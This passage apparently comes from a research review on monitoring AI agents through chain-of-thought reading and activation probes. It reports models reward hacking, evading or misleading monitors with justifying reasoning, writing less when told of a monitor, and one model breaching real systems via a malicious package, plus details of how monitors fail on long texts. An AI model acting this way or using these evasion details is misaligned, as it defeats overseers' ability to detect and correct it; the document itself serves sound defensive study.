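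Researchers also don't know how many of the successes so far occurred because the models needed to write out their reasoning to do the task, which limits how far anyone can extrapolate from them. A high catch rate on easy tasks shows that today's models tend to reveal their plans in the chain of thought, but it doesn't show that a future model would have to.

### How much the reasoning helps

In practice, models that misbehave often describe plainly what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and a model that explained it was transferring money because a website had told it to.

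Korbak and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI as evidence that monitors can catch misbehaviour more effectively when they read the chain of thought than when they see only the actions. Baker and colleagues studied models that cheat on coding tasks during training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also found that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. This is a reason to keep a monitor's verdicts out of training, which takes some care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

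In January 2026, METR compared monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning. When the agent was GPT-5, access raised the monitors' detection rate for side tasks by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR offers two possible explanations. It had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which could leave out the incriminating sentence. Monitors also caught Claude very often without reading its reasoning, so there was less room for improvement. METR's result for GPT-5 is strong evidence that reading the reasoning can make a large difference, but the gain depends on the agent and on how much a monitor can already detect from its actions.

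METR also found that models capable of longer tasks were better monitors and were better at completing side tasks unnoticed. A company that upgrades its agents without upgrading its monitors may therefore miss more of the agents' side tasks.

A test in which a human played the agent also supports monitoring the chain of thought. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. That conclusion depends on models planning in their chain of thought as openly as a person does in private notes.

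### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its chain of thought it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

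Anthropic later ran one of its asynchronous monitors on the transcripts of three of the incidents. The monitor consisted of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a filter. On the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The table also includes the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which judges each proposed action before it takes effect. The last column gives the share of actions the classifier would have blocked.

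| Incident | Asynchronous monitor, with reasoning | Asynchronous monitor, without reasoning | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions; probably missed | About 50% of actions | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions during the attack; caught | No figure | 55% |
| Internal research model | Caught | Probably missed | 7% |

The internal research model shows the opposite effect from Mythos 5. It noticed the harm it was causing and wrote about it. The harm is hard to detect from the actions alone, and Anthropic thinks the monitor would have missed the incident if the model had not written about it. The auto-mode classifier did badly on the same transcript, possibly because the transcript looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block.

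For example, suppose the agent in the airline transcript had written in step 2, "The limit applies to single payments, and each flight is a separate payment, so I don't need approval." The actions are the same, but the monitor now has an explanation for them. Without the airline's full refund policy, it can't tell that the explanation is wrong, and it might give the transcript a lower score than it would have given the actions alone.

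The monitor looks for signs that the agent knows it is doing something wrong, and an agent whose reasoning has concluded that its action is allowed shows none. The attack was also hard for the Mythos 5 monitor to judge because whether it was harmful depended on whether the systems were real, and the most detailed account of that came from the agent itself.

Anthropic calls the problem *biased reasoning*, meaning that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing, so it may not have been lying. When Anthropic showed individual tool results to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence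 was unambiguous.

People can make the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now accepts that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found this effect earlier in a controlled test. The researchers gave a small monitor a set of rules and a model's final answer, with and without the model's chain of thought. They then selected the cases where the monitor correctly detected a violation from the answer alone but judged the same answer compliant when it also had the reasoning. Because the monitor had judged these answers correctly without the reasoning, the reasoning must have misled it. The paper suggests that small monitors are particularly vulnerable, but the Mythos 5 case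 shows that a large one can fail too. The monitor in that case, Opus 4.8, is a capable model, although weaker than the one it was monitoring.

The two Mythos 5 percentages describe actions within a single long transcript, so they are not recall figures for many independent incidents. There is also no matching false positive rate. A monitor that sees hacking commands without any explanation might also flag half the actions in a properly authorised exercise, which would make the 50% less impressive. Still, the drop to 1% shows that a justification can almost entirely suppress a monitor's response.

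These figures come from Anthropic's own test, although Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology outlet, attributes them to METR. METR later reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied solely on Anthropic's report, so it does not independently measure these figures. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the incidents.

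### Scoring actions and reasoning separately

A monitor can limit the damage from a persuasive justification by scoring each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and flagging the transcript if *either* score passes its threshold. Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, because a convincing excuse could bring the average below the threshold even when the actions alone score high.

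Let *r*₁ and *f*₁ be the recall and false positive rate of the monitor with the reasoning, and *r*₂ and *f*₂ those of the monitor without it. For the two together:

recall ≥ max(r₁, r₂)

false positive rate ≤ f₁ + f₂

If a company can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless transcripts, it can set each of two monitors to a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which guarantees that the combined rate stays within the limit. The stricter thresholds mean that each monitor catches somewhat less by itself, and the company has to pay for two runs. This is worthwhile if the monitors miss different cases, and Anthropic's three incidents suggest that they do. The run without reasoning flagged many of Mythos 5's actions, and the run with reasoning caught the internal research model.

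A large gap between the two scores can also help a reviewer find a claim to check. If the score falls sharply once the monitor can read the reasoning, some claim in the reasoning made the actions look acceptable. The claim will often be true, because unusual actions can have good reasons. But a person, or a second program with access to other records, can check it, for instance by confirming whether the server belonged to the exercise.

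Another option is to change what the monitor judges. The monitor in *Catching rationalization in the act* judges whether the hint drove the answer, so a well-argued answer can still count as motivated. A developer could similarly have the monitor judge whether an agent would have accepted the same argument if the agent had not needed it to finish the task.

Splitting the work between models may also help. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* tested an "extract-and-evaluate" monitor, which first picks out the relevant material and then scores it. In the setting where it helped most, this monitor caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the best of four simpler designs.

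Korbak and colleagues suggest letting monitors question the agent. Anthropic asked the models from the incidents follow-up questions. The internal research model acknowledged its biased reasoning, but Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its response. An agent's answers to a monitor therefore need checking as much as its original reasoning does.

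*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* describes using a larger monitor for every case as computationally infeasible at scale, and discusses passing doubtful cases from small monitors to larger ones instead. This works only if the small monitor flags the case as doubtful, and a convincing excuse in the chain of thought can prevent that.

Anthropic plans to make its asynchronous monitor more robust to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it runs an additional classifier on internal use of its models, with instructions aimed at incidents like these. It also concludes that developers need to red-team CoT monitors specifically against biased reasoning. Testing only on agents that openly state their bad intentions would not have revealed the Mythos 5 failure in advance.

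## How far written reasoning can be relied on

Even a monitor that can't be fooled by excuses is of little use when the written reasoning leaves out important information. Researchers therefore also measure three properties of the reasoning itself. *Faithfulness* is how closely the text matches the computation that produced the model's answer. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can determine what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. *CoT controllability* is how often a model can change its written reasoning as instructed. High controllability is a problem for monitoring because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it.

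An agent can show one of these properties without the others. Suppose the airline's refund agent splits the refund to avoid waiting for a supervisor, but writes that each flight is a separate payment and needs no approval. The reasoning is unfaithful because the stated reason is false, yet a monitor could still use it to predict that the agent will make two payments. An agent's notes could also be faithful but hard to monitor, if they were accurate but written in a shorthand that no monitor can follow. And an agent with high controllability might never use that ability to hide anything.

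### How researchers measure them

Faithfulness is the hardest to measure, because nobody can read the computation directly and compare it with the text. Researchers change one thing in the question, such as adding a hint, and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its September 2026 flagship model, includes such a test on health questions. The change shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of the change.

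Such a test is informative only if the hint affects the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) therefore leaves out cases where adding the hint changed the model's output less than 5% of the time. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an answer as caused by the hint only if the model would not have given it without the hint.

Some of the answers that match the hint would have occurred anyway, and the scoring has to allow for this. Suppose a model answers B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 70% of runs with one. The hint then caused at least 50 of every 70 B answers, or 71%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of these answers that a monitor attributes to the hint by that minimum share, and caps the result at 1:

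score = min(share attributed to the hint / minimum share caused by the hint, 1)

If the monitor attributes 40% of the B answers to the hint, the score is 0.40 / 0.71, or about 0.56. A monitor that always attributed the answer to the hint would get a perfect score, so the formula needs a separate check for false positives.

OpenAI's monitorability score already includes that check, since false alarms lower the score. In one test, Impossible Coding Tasks, the monitor uses the chain of thought to judge whether the model cheated to get around a constraint. The monitor's answers are compared with a grader's record of what the model did.

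A controllability test is simpler. A researcher might ask a model a genetics question and tell it not to use the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The model passes if the word doesn't appear there.

A controllability score can't replace a monitorability test. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the kind of instruction and the kind of monitorability test.

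### OpenAI's monitorability tests

OpenAI published its main set of monitorability tests in December 2025, with the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three types:

- *Intervention* tests check whether a monitor can tell that a hint or similar change influenced the model's answer.
- *Process* tests check whether it can identify the steps the model took, for example on a problem that can only be solved with certain theorems.
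- *Outcome-property* tests check whether it can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

The main result was that monitors did far better with the chain of thought than with outputs alone. Monitorability also generally rose as models reasoned for longer. An operator can therefore often make a model easier to monitor by letting it think for longer, though this takes more computation and slows its answers. A model that solves a problem in fewer words may be cheaper to run but leaves less reasoning to monitor.

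### CoT-Control

In March 2026, researchers from three universities and OpenAI published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure controllability. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to add a given word to every sentence.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports how often at least 13 models followed instructions in their reasoning. Scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. In the same study, models followed such instructions up to 69.3% of the time in their final outputs, which suggests that they understood the instructions but struggled to apply them while reasoning. GPT-5.2, for example, was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning,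 and then used it four more times.

Larger open-weight models had more control over their reasoning than smaller ones. Control fell as reasoning got longer and tasks got harder. It also fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its control score by at most four percentage points.

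This looked reassuring at the time because it suggested that the training that makes models reason well also makes their reasoning harder to manipulate. However, the researchers did not try to train a model to control its reasoning, and their models were following a user's instructions rather than pursuing aims of their own.

Scores are also hard to compare unless the reasoning is equally long. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,500 tokens. That doesn't show how it would do at 1,000 tokens, where control is easier.

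### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI reported a very different result for Astra. The first column below comes from OpenAI's run of CoT-Control, and the other two come from AISI tests that OpenAI includes in the card. The *time horizon* is how long a person takes to solve the maths problems that the model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning.

| Model | Control over reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | Control in AISI's test | Time horizon without written reasoning |
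|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | No figure | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% | 30.9 minutes |

Control had already risen more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the change began before Astra. The increase appeared in all three question sets that OpenAI reports and in all eight kinds of instruction. AISI's percentages are higher than OpenAI's, but both tests show a large rise. AISI also found that control still weakens considerably as reasoning gets longer.

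OpenAI asked GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra to alternate between uppercase and lowercase letters in their reasoning while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether to obey, Sol switched from prose to mostly symbols, and Astra complied immediately. All three got the answer right. OpenAI also asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it still answered correctly. Recalling a name takes little reasoning, so this example doesn't show that Astra could hide a complicated plan.

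Astra also did worse than Sol in the monitorability tests. Its chain of thought was less informative at most reasoning lengths, and a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions did worse with Astra too. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty and often left out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer, but it remained in two tests.

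Astra's wording explains part of the rest. On the impossible coding tasks, it often described its cheating as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more likely to describe its own as getting around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this offers limited reassurance. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully. In two other tests, OpenAI found that the monitor's mistakes in judging Sol caused the difference.

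OpenAI also tested how telling Astra about a monitor affects its behavior. It instructed the model to attack a planted target in a test environment, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to evade detection, Astra wrote substantially less, some successful attacks contained no reasoning, and the monitor caught far fewer. A monitor that also read the actions still caught every attack. In a different test, where Astra had to underperform on purpose, the same kind of warning made little difference. When OpenAI explicitly told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes did so even when the monitor could see its actions.

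OpenAI released Astra anyway, largely because its alignment tests suggest that the model is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Some of that evidence depends on the ability that declined, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but a model that writes down less incriminating reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving better. Tests that score actions avoid this problem, and Astra did better on those too. In a set of very hard cybersecurity tasks, Astra never attacked a planted target, while Sol attacked it in 55.4% of cases. Astra therefore seems to behave better than Sol, but the difference in flags is not a good measure of how much better.

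Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

### Why the reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's main bet for checking whether alignment training works in new situations. He now thinks that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, for three reasons:

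1. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool calls. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the reasoning it leaves alone and the behaviour it trains.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

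The first reason is indirect *optimisation pressure*. Baker and colleagues applied this pressure directly when they penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not grade Astra's reasoning directly to any significant extent. Rewards for clear, polite messages might still affect the reasoning if the same model writes both in the same working session. That would fit Pachocki's account, but OpenAI has not shown that these rewards caused the decline in Astra.

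The timing is also puzzling, because Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, while the CoT-Control researchers had seen it fall during this kind of training. Their finding may have been true of the models they tested but not of reinforcement learning in general.

The evidence for Pachocki's third reason is stronger. AISI's estimate of the time horizon for unwritten reasoning grew nearly ninefold between Sol and Astra, though AISI warns that Astra's estimate may be too high if some of the test problems appeared in its training data. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the existing problems are too short to measure Astra well, but even the lower end is more than twice AISI's estimate for Sol.

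This weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. The argument still holds for sufficiently hard tasks, but fewer tasks are now hard enough for it to apply. OpenAI also found that Astra's control over its written reasoning rose together with its ability to work without it. One plausible explanation is that a model that doesn't need the text to reach its answer can write something else instead, as Astra did with the sunlit desk.

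Some tasks still seem to be beyond Astra's unwritten reasoning. OpenAI asked it to work secretly, during ordinary programming, on maths problems that took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some, but a monitor that could read everything and was looking for unrelated maths detected the work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A monitor with a less specific target might do worse.

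A different architecture, the *looped* language model, could further reduce the need for text. It sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. In the earlier example of a model with 100 layers and a plan with 300 dependent steps, three passes would be enough to complete the plan without writing anything down. The chain of thought would then no longer be the only working memory for long plans.

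Whether Astra works like this is not publicly known. Shortly before Astra's release, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had developed it partly with a technique that makes models more capable and hides their reasoning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Pachocki called that report confused but gave no details, and he did not deny that the model used greater depth.

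OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise in *controllability*. This leaves open whether the architecture changed at all, and whether a change helps explain why Astra can do so much without written reasoning. The measured decline in monitorability is well documented, but attributing it to Astra's internal design is still speculation.

### Ways to preserve monitorability, and what they cost

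The most established precaution is to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. Pachocki explains that OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. If users read the reasoning, a company would face pressure to make it presentable, most obviously by training on it.

This precaution prevents developers from fixing problems they can see. AISI found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more unclear phrases. Rewarding clearer prose would be a simple fix, but it would also put pressure on the reasoning and might make it less faithful. Training against reasoning that is too long or shows an objectionable intention carries the same risk.

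Hiding the reasoning also makes outsiders depend on the developer. The airline would usually receive only a summary of its agent's reasoning, and in AISI's tests on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of summaries were missing. So the airline could do little chain-of-thought monitoring of its own.

The precaution is hard to follow consistently. Anthropic, for example, accidentally trained on its models' reasoning. Following the precaution may also not be enough. OpenAI largely did so with Astra, as far as the company can tell, but monitorability still fell.

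A developer could instead train models to be easier to monitor, which is the aim of *Learning to Be Monitored*. But a model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor used in training and leaves out what a different monitor would need. OpenAI is looking for training methods that avoid this. Until one works, longer reasoning is the safer option, although it adds computation to every request and some of Astra's problems remained even at greater lengths.

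Publishing scores lets outsiders notice a decline. OpenAI has reported controllability since GPT-5.4 Thinking and now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Other developers can use the same public tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because that model shows its full chain of thought. The two did equally well on the process tests and on one test of gaming a task. A developer can't make this comparison with a competitor's model if its reasoning is hidden, so published scores will often come from the company that built the model.

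Models might also manipulate monitorability tests. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, its score fell, but asking it to be more monitorable did not raise the score. This is mildly reassuring, because a model would need to raise its score to appear safer than it is. But the result comes from a single test, and a later model might be able to raise its score.

Publishing a score has more effect if a bad score leads to a decision. OpenAI promises not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't give a number for the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better at evasion in some tests, came close to the limit or passed it.

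If one developer gives up a more capable design because its reasoning is harder to read, a competitor can adopt the design and gain an advantage. No single company can solve this problem, but a shared limit would address it. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, enforced by independent auditors, governments or international bodies. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist.

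A monitorability standard would slow progress, including on systems that could protect people against dangerous AI. Pachocki considers the need for such protection the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he doesn't think it excuses recklessness. The standard would also require developers to agree on a test and give auditors access to their models' full reasoning, which many developers now keep private.

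OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations, which could work even when a model writes nothing down.

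## Probes that read internal activations

A probe turns a model's activations into a risk score. Developers train it on activations from labeled texts, then run it alongside the deployed model.

### How a linear probe works

At any given layer, the model represents each token as a vector *h*, typically several thousand numbers long. A linear probe has one weight for each of those numbers, collected in a vector *w*, and a single constant *b*. Its score for the token is

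score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot product w·h multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ turns this sum, the *logit*, into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a higher logit means more suspicion.

To fit *w* and *b*, the developer runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations, and looks for the values that minimise binary cross-entropy, the penalty described earlier for Anthropic's output classifier. The model's own parameters don't change. With *y* as the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), *p* as the probe's current score and η as the step size, each step of plain gradient descent is

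w ← w + η Σ (y − p) h

b ← b + η Σ (y − p)

Take a toy model with only three numbers per token and two training examples, a harmful token with *h* = (2, 0, 1) and a harmless one with *h* = (0, 2, 1). The probe starts with all its weights at zero, so both tokens score 0.5. The errors (y − p) are +0.5 and −0.5. With η = 1, the new weights are

w = 0.5 × (2, 0, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 2, 1) = (1, −1, 0)

and *b* stays at 0. The harmful token now has a logit of 2 and a score of 0.88, and the harmless one has a logit of −2 and a score of 0.12. A new token with *h* = (1.5, 0.5, 3) gets a logit of 1 and a score of 0.73. Its third number is the largest but has no effect, because that number was the same in both training examples.

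A quicker method, *difference in means*, skips the gradient steps and sets *w* to the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. In the toy example this gives (2, −2, 0), which points in the same direction. A probe doesn't change the activations, but researchers can also push them along such a direction to change the model's behaviour, which they call steering.

The developer also has to choose a layer. The usual method is to train a probe on every layer and keep the one that does best on validation examples, labelled texts held back from training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the layer halfway through the model. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several layers, along with a small additional layer that combines the probes' outputs. This matched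 or slightly beat the best single layer and made the search unnecessary. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also reads many layers at once.

### From token scores to one verdict

A text of a thousand tokens produces a thousand logits, and the monitor has to *pool* them into a single score. There are four common rules:

- The *mean* gives every token the same weight.
- The *maximum* keeps only the highest logit.
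- *Attention pooling* takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count for more.
- A *rolling window* averages each run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

Attention pooling needs a second learned vector, *q*, to set the weights. With *v* for the vector that scores each token and *h*ⱼ for the activation at token *j*, the pooled score is

Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ)

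The choice of pooling method matters most for long inputs. Suppose harmful tokens have a logit of 6 and harmless ones −1, and the monitor flags a text if the pooled logit is above 0. Suppose also that attention pooling gives high-scoring tokens 20 times the weight of the others. The table compares three invented texts: a 20-token message with a 10-token harmful request, a 10,000-token document containing the same request, and a harmless 10,000-token document in which one token wrongly gets a logit of 6.

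| Pooling rule | Short harmful text | Long harmful text | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 5.7 | −0.86 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 6 | 6 | −0.3 |

All four rules catch the request in the short text. In the long one, thousands of harmless tokens dilute the request until the mean misses it. Attention pooling works on longer texts than the mean does but eventually fails too, because even a weight of 20 is small against 9,990 other tokens. The maximum catches the request at any length, but it also flags the harmless document because of a single mistaken token, and the chance of such a token grows with length. The rolling window classifies all three texts correctly because one mistaken token can't raise the average of ten by much. It would have trouble with harm spread thinly over a whole document.

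Some probes read only the last token instead of pooling across tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested this on seven reasoning models, using activations from the prompt and the chain of thought to predict whether the final reply would be harmful. The last-token probes had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for mean pooling and 92.5% for the maximum. The last-token score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on where the text ended.

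### Why a probe costs so little

A separate classifier has to process the whole text itself, which could double the cost of a service if the classifier is as large as the model it protects. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. If it reads 5,000 activation values per token, a linear probe needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 60 billion for a model with 30 billion parameters.

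More elaborate pooling adds little computation. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe with attention pooling can update its result as each token arrives, without a new calculation over the whole text. The probe keeps running totals of the weighted scores and the weights, and divides the first total by the second.

Reading activations in a busy service takes little additional computation, but someone has to build and maintain software that works out which activations belong to which request. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, a post by a company that sells tools for studying the inside of models, explains why this is hard. A server merges tokens from many users' requests into one long list to keep its chips busy. It also splits long prompts into chunks and may spread a large model over eight processors.

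### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose this subject partly because such requests are hard to identify. A request to attack a system can look very similar to a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming.

The researchers trained the probes on only 3,175 texts, nearly all of them short. Users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, so the researchers also tested the probes on harmful requests placed within very long passages of ordinary code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of these long attacks, compared with 14% of the short ones. A probe with attention pooling missed 88% of the long attacks.

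Training on long prompts fixes this, but the activations no longer fit in the memory of the training hardware, and training cost 22 times as much. The researchers therefore looked for probes that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. They tried these designs:

- *Moving average*: a linear probe that keeps a running average in which recent tokens count most, and takes its highest value.
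- *MultiMax*: a probe with several scoring vectors, called heads, each of which picks out its own highest-scoring token. The probe adds up the results.
- *Rolling attention*: attention pooling within windows of ten tokens, followed by the maximum over all windows.
- *AlphaEvolve designs*: probes found by Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs, and both of those that the researchers selected had come to resemble MultiMax.

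The attention, MultiMax and rolling attention probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, so they aren't strictly linear. For comparison, the researchers had three Gemini models classify the same prompts using written instructions.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
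| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
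| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |

The weighted error combines results from nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. This weighting makes sense for a product, but it can hide a serious weakness. The plain attention probe has a lower weighted error than Flash Lite even though it misses nearly nine in ten long attacks.

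The results follow the pattern of the invented example. Mean and attention pooling miss harm in long texts. MultiMax and the moving average catch it but raise many more false alarms. The windowed probe does reasonably well at both catching harm and avoiding false alarms. Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. The design of the probe mattered much more than random variation between training runs. Choosing the best of 100 runs typically lowered the weighted error by about 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by about 3.9.

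In Kramár and colleagues' results table, the language models Flash and Pro both rank ahead of every probe, although the researchers state in places that their best probes outperform the models. Given the wide error bars, it is fair to call the best probes about as good as the models, but not better. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing about 8% of prompts from a probe to Flash produced a lower error than using either alone.

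Every monitor had trouble with some kinds of attack. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation, and Flash missed 14%. The selected probe missed 42% of the prompts that another model had rewritten to get past monitors, and Flash missed 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. That would be 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts, so a service could hardly block users based on the probe's score alone.

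The study informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini to detect cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues give few details about the deployed probes, whose error rates could differ considerably from those in the table. They tested probes only on the model's inputs and left its outputs to future work.

### What the model's own activations add

One reason to use a probe is that it needs little compute. Another is the hope that activations contain information about the model's behaviour that the text doesn't. In October 2026, Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested part of this idea in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*

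The researchers gave models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Each prompt included a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the monitor had to determine whether the hint had changed the answer. To get the correct labels, the researchers ran each model with and without the hint and compared the answers. They turned off the chain of thought, so the models answered with a single letter.

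The monitor was more powerful than a linear probe. It was a small set of additional weights (a *LoRA adapter*) that the researchers switched on in the same model after the conversation ended. The adapted model could then use its stored computations from the whole conversation to answer a yes-or-no question about its earlier behaviour.

The researchers then trained a separate monitor for each of several versions of the conversation. One monitor worked from the original run. The others worked from new runs in which the same model processed a slightly different version, but they still had to predict what had happened in the *original* run. The last row of the table uses no trained monitor, only the gap between the log-probabilities that the model assigned to its two possible answers. The figures are AUROC.

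| What the monitor works from | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the two answers only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

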